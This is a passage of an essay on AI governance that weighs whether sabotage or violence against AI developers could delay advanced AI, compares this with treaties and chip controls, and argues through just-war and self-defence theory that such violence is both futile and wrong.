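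If other developers always carry on, a researcher who resigns in protest changes nothing, because somebody else takes the job. A company that pauses loses its customers to rivals, and a country that bans frontier AI loses the industry to its neighbours. Yudkowsky says AI researchers use this reasoning to explain why they keep their enormous salaries. He thinks the reasoning is correct, whether or not it excuses them.

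So he accepts much of the objection. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he recalls telling supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country could take their jobs, or kill them, just as easily. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. The rule matters because a purely domestic ban leaves foreign developers with all their chips and may free more for them to buy.

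Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would go much further. Governments would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Every developer would lose the means and the permission to continue at the same time. Redundancy protects an industry when some of its members escape the damage, so it would not protect against a rule that binds them all.

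A law can also apply to chips that nobody has made yet, and governments can keep it in place year after year, which no private attacker could do. Suppose the world's computing power would double every nine months, but a treaty slows this to every 18 months. After three years, computing power has doubled twice instead of four times, which puts it 18 months behind schedule, and it falls another six months behind each year. After a one-time loss of computing power, the gap shrinks instead, because the planned chips keep arriving.

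Such a treaty would still depend on force. Yudkowsky says that if diplomacy failed, the countries behind it should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He says this differs from private violence because everyone would know the rule in advance and could avoid the penalty by obeying it.

His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of the system despite their hostility, because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

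Yudkowsky does not try to measure how much nuclear restraint came from treaties, and some governments may never have wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea did build one. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban with that many exceptions would fail, but someone who mainly wants more time would consider it a great success. The precedent is therefore better evidence that law can slow a technology than that law can stop one.

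Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, offers a broader set of precedents in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people exaggerate the economic forces behind technology, and that they treat any temporary delay as no delay and any regulation with gaps as worthless. She points out that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on their own work, and rules prohibiting certain experiments followed. Many countries have independently held back from cloning humans.

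A valuable technology can be delayed even when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These examples undermine the idea that somebody always carries on when others stop, but they apply less well to AI today. Grace wrote a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the industry was far smaller, and none of her cases involved several companies racing to sell a product to more than a billion people.

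She also questions whether rivals have good reason to race. In her simple model, two players each own goods worth ten units, and building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, but any building may destroy everything. She sets the chance of destruction at zero, one half and one. If it is p, the first player can expect these results:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
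|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Player does not build | −10 | 0 |

When p is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do what the other does, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. Above 90%, neither should build. Grace made up the payoffs, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies. But the model shows that developers' will to carry on depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Good evidence of danger could change every developer's mind at once, whereas an attack on one developer gives the others no new reason to think AI is dangerous.

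Others think redundancy would defeat even a treaty. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI has huge commercial value and a low barrier to entry, so anyone with enough computing power could break the rules. Another commenter thought governments would act only after a disaster or a near miss. For example, the first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

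A commenter who lives in Russia asked how a ban would work in countries without the rule of law, then gave a reason it might work. When the Russian government failed to block the software that people use to get round its censorship, it ordered technology companies to block customers who used it, and they obeyed.

Better methods are a harder problem for a treaty. Suppose it lets unsupervised projects use 1% of the computing power behind today's best models, and new methods halve the amount needed every nine months. A project within the limit could match today's best models after about five years (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 halvings). Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2022, in a passage that Grace quotes, that restraint by all the powerful developers would only gain time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research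 as well, although a shortage of computing power for experiments would itself slow the research.

Supporters of a ban do not claim to have solved this. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an international halt and think governments should first build an "off switch", the monitoring, legal powers and institutions needed to impose one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They call the plan difficult to implement, and their agenda of roughly 400 research questions includes how to enforce a long moratorium through controls on chips. They also consider a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. This would slow AI too, but they rate the risk of war as high in that world and low under a coordinated halt.

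The objection is therefore right about isolated measures. A single resignation or one company's pause gains little time directly, and a national ban gains only as much as the country's lead over the rest. But lawful measures, unlike attacks, can lead to a shared rule. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that local laws make it easier for other places to pass similar ones, until a group of countries is ready to press for a global agreement. Another replied that some local efforts help build such a coalition, while political violence makes that harder. This political harm would be a reason against violence even if the delay were longer.

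### Is a short delay worth having?

Yudkowsky treats a small delay as nearly worthless because everyone would still die, only slightly later. One commenter disagreed, writing that if Google were leading the race and its AI laboratory closed, the world might gain months to pass international laws or make progress on safety. The commenter was defending lawful local measures, but anyone who values time could say the same about a delay from any cause.

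Grace makes the fullest case for the value of time, though she too is discussing lawful means. One extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years, so even a tiny fraction of that time spent on the problem would be a lot of work. Governments change, and countries that cannot cooperate now may be able to later. Public opinion can also shift quickly in response to new evidence, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic in February 2020.

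She also lists reasons why a delay might be worth less than it seems. Safety research may go better when researchers have more advanced systems to study, in which case slowing down later would be wiser. Money and chips that developers don't use now may also pile up and make later progress faster. She finds each reason plausible but knows of no decisive analysis.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker where it treats a small delay as no delay. But extra time helps only if people can use it well. Suppose that superintelligence is five years away and an attack delays it by one week, adding 0.4% more time. If the attack also made work on safety and international agreement 0.4% less productive over those five years, that loss would cancel the gain. A week would be a large effect for one attack, since losing 1% of the world's computing power would cause a delay of only about four days.

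There are good reasons to expect such a loss of productivity. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that companies under attack would treat employees who raised safety concerns as security threats. Those employees are among the people best placed to use any extra time. The essay also argues that violence would move the dispute from argument, where safety advocates can compete, to physical force, where states and corporations have overwhelming advantages. Governments that felt threatened would probably also become more secretive about AI, and countries find it harder to agree on limits when they cannot see what others are doing.

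Some commenters thought attacks might work through fear rather than damage. One wrote that terrorism "causes terror which can change behavior" and draws attention to a cause. Another, who wanted to understand attackers to calm them, guessed that they hope to make AI work less attractive. Neither gave evidence that fear would have these effects in AI companies.

Others replied that frightened developers would not simply give up, since companies can pay for guards and move staff. Governments that see AI as a military priority would also protect its developers. One commenter argued that overcoming those governments by force would be much harder than winning the political argument. Another wrote that destructive acts may change something locally but destabilize everything around them, so a reasonable person who has to keep dealing with others would almost never choose them.

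Yudkowsky also notes that some people who want faster AI progress have taunted its opponents for not turning to violence. He reasons that they would not do this if they thought violence would work. The taunts are fair evidence of who expects to benefit politically, but weak evidence about whether violence would delay AI, because the people posting them may not know how a laboratory's staff would react to an attack. According to a commenter, one of the posts he quotes was a joke making the same point as Yudkowsky.

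There is almost no direct evidence on deterrence. Research on lost scientists and damaged factories does not isolate the effect of fear, and outsiders cannot count how many Iranians left nuclear work or refused to join it after the killings of nuclear scientists. Nobody appears to have measured whether threats make AI researchers resign, keep graduates away or raise the cost of investment.

The attack on Altman's house does not fill the gap, and it is not clear that there was a second attack. TheZvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, quotes reports that police arrested two people near the house two days after the attack for negligently firing a gun. OpenAI said the incident had no connection to Altman.

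Without such evidence, nobody can quantify the effect of fear, and the futility argument is less certain here than it is about the loss of one firm or one researcher's skill. This uncertainty does not make intimidation a promising way to slow AI. Fear in one company or country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, as the loss of a laboratory would. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's worry that criticism mostly discourages the most careful AI companies and lets reckless ones get ahead. Fear could have the same effect if employees who already had doubts left first.

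### Would violence be right if it worked?

After the attack on Altman's home, some readers asked whether people who called violence futile would approve of it if it were practical. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said he would. He pointed to his older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people are so good at inventing noble reasons for harmful acts that they should distrust their own.

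A commenter explained that the question keeps coming up because most people expect to hear that terrorism is wrong. When they instead hear a long argument that it would not work, they suspect the speaker has set aside ordinary morality and might do anything if the calculation changed.

The suspicion rests on a mistake about what a success condition means. Just war theory, a body of moral thought about when countries may fight, requires a reasonable prospect of success. *Against the Odds* (2024), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, takes "reasonable" to mean that the chance of winning is not very low. A government that orders soldiers into a hopeless war wastes their lives, and civilians die too. McInerney's *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion* says the success requirement is widely considered one of six, all of which a country must meet before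 it may go to war.

If each requirement is necessary, a war that fails any one of them is ruled out, but meeting one is not enough to permit it. For example, a country that could easily conquer its neighbour has a good prospect of success but no right to invade. Similarly, the fact that an attack would not work can be a sound reason to call it wrong, but the fact that it would work does not make it permissible.

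The condition has critics because it seems to favour bullies. The stronger the aggressor, the smaller the victim's chance of success and the harder resistance is to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), revised in September 2026, describes the philosopher Daniel Statman's case of Wayne, who is surrounded by people who want to kill him. Wayne could shoot one or two of them but would almost certainly still die. If force is justified only when it can succeed, he has to submit, and Statman thinks any theory with this result is mistaken. He argues that Wayne can still defend his honour, even though he cannot save his life. Other philosophers describe such resistance as protest or punishment.

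Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success comes from the authority and responsibility of political leaders, so it applies to war but not to one person fighting off an attacker. Personal self-defence still has a weaker requirement: Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes Uniacke's view that people cannot call force self-defence if they do not believe it can fend off the threat at least to some extent.

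Neither Statman's case nor Uniacke's distinction justifies attacks on AI developers. Wayne shoots people who are about to kill him, when nobody can help him and nobody else is in danger. Someone who attacks a company to save humanity makes a choice for billions of people who never asked for it. That looks more like starting a war than fending off an attacker, and a private person has no authority to start a war.

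Even if an attack would delay AI by years, it would still have to meet the other requirements for justifying harm. Philosophers usually divide these into necessity, meaning that no less harmful means are available, and proportionality, meaning that the good achieved is great enough to justify the harm.

In a later reply to the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, Uniacke uses an 1884 English court case to show that these are different tests. Two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy so that they and another man could survive until rescue. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died. The killing was therefore necessary for their survival, and it succeeded, but the court still refused to treat it as the lesser evil.

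Harm to innocent people counts heavily in the proportionality test. A fire or an explosion can kill a family, a neighbour, a cleaner or a firefighter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such people keep their right not to be harmed, and only a much greater good can override it. Anyone who appeals to the survival of humanity has to show that the attack would secure it, and delaying AI does not.

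The attacker may also be wrong about the danger. The encyclopedia describes a homeowner who aims a gun at an innocent man because he looks exactly like his twin, an escaped murderer. Many philosophers think she is morally responsible for the threat she poses, even though her mistake is reasonable, and that the innocent man may defend himself against her. AI researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI would kill anyone, so a person who used violence based on one side's forecast could be attacking people who threaten nobody.

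The necessity test compares sabotage with lawful alternatives, such as campaigning for a law. One objection is that these alternatives do not count because they are unlikely to work. The chance of success does matter. The encyclopedia suggests that killing an attacker may be necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10% chance. But if redundancy makes sabotage unlikely to achieve anything, it is both more harmful than campaigning and less likely to work, so it cannot be necessary. This is the only part of the moral argument that depends largely on evidence that sabotage would be futile.

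A commenter asked what people should do if the law refuses to act. The belief that lawful routes have closed seems to matter in practice. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point finds it in earlier episodes of violence against new technologies, together with concentrated harm and visible people to blame. But even when politics is slow, people who fear AI can still vote, publish, protest, sue and try to persuade developers. If all of these failed, the harm to innocent people and the attacker's lack of authority would still count against an attack.

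Many opponents of violence do not think the question should depend on a calculation. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they’re serving". One reason for a firm rule is that people with extreme beliefs are poor judges of when to make an exception. The commenter who described the public's suspicion tentatively suggested another reason, which is that people most need to trust each other when the stakes are highest, and they cannot do so if anyone may turn violent after concluding that the world is at risk.

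A firm rule against harming people also has a practical advantage over a forecast of how long sabotage would delay AI. The forecast depends on how fast chip production grows and how far apart the leading companies are, and both can change within a year. Such changes could weaken the argument that sabotage is futile, but the family in the house and the cleaner in the office would still have the same right not to be harmed.
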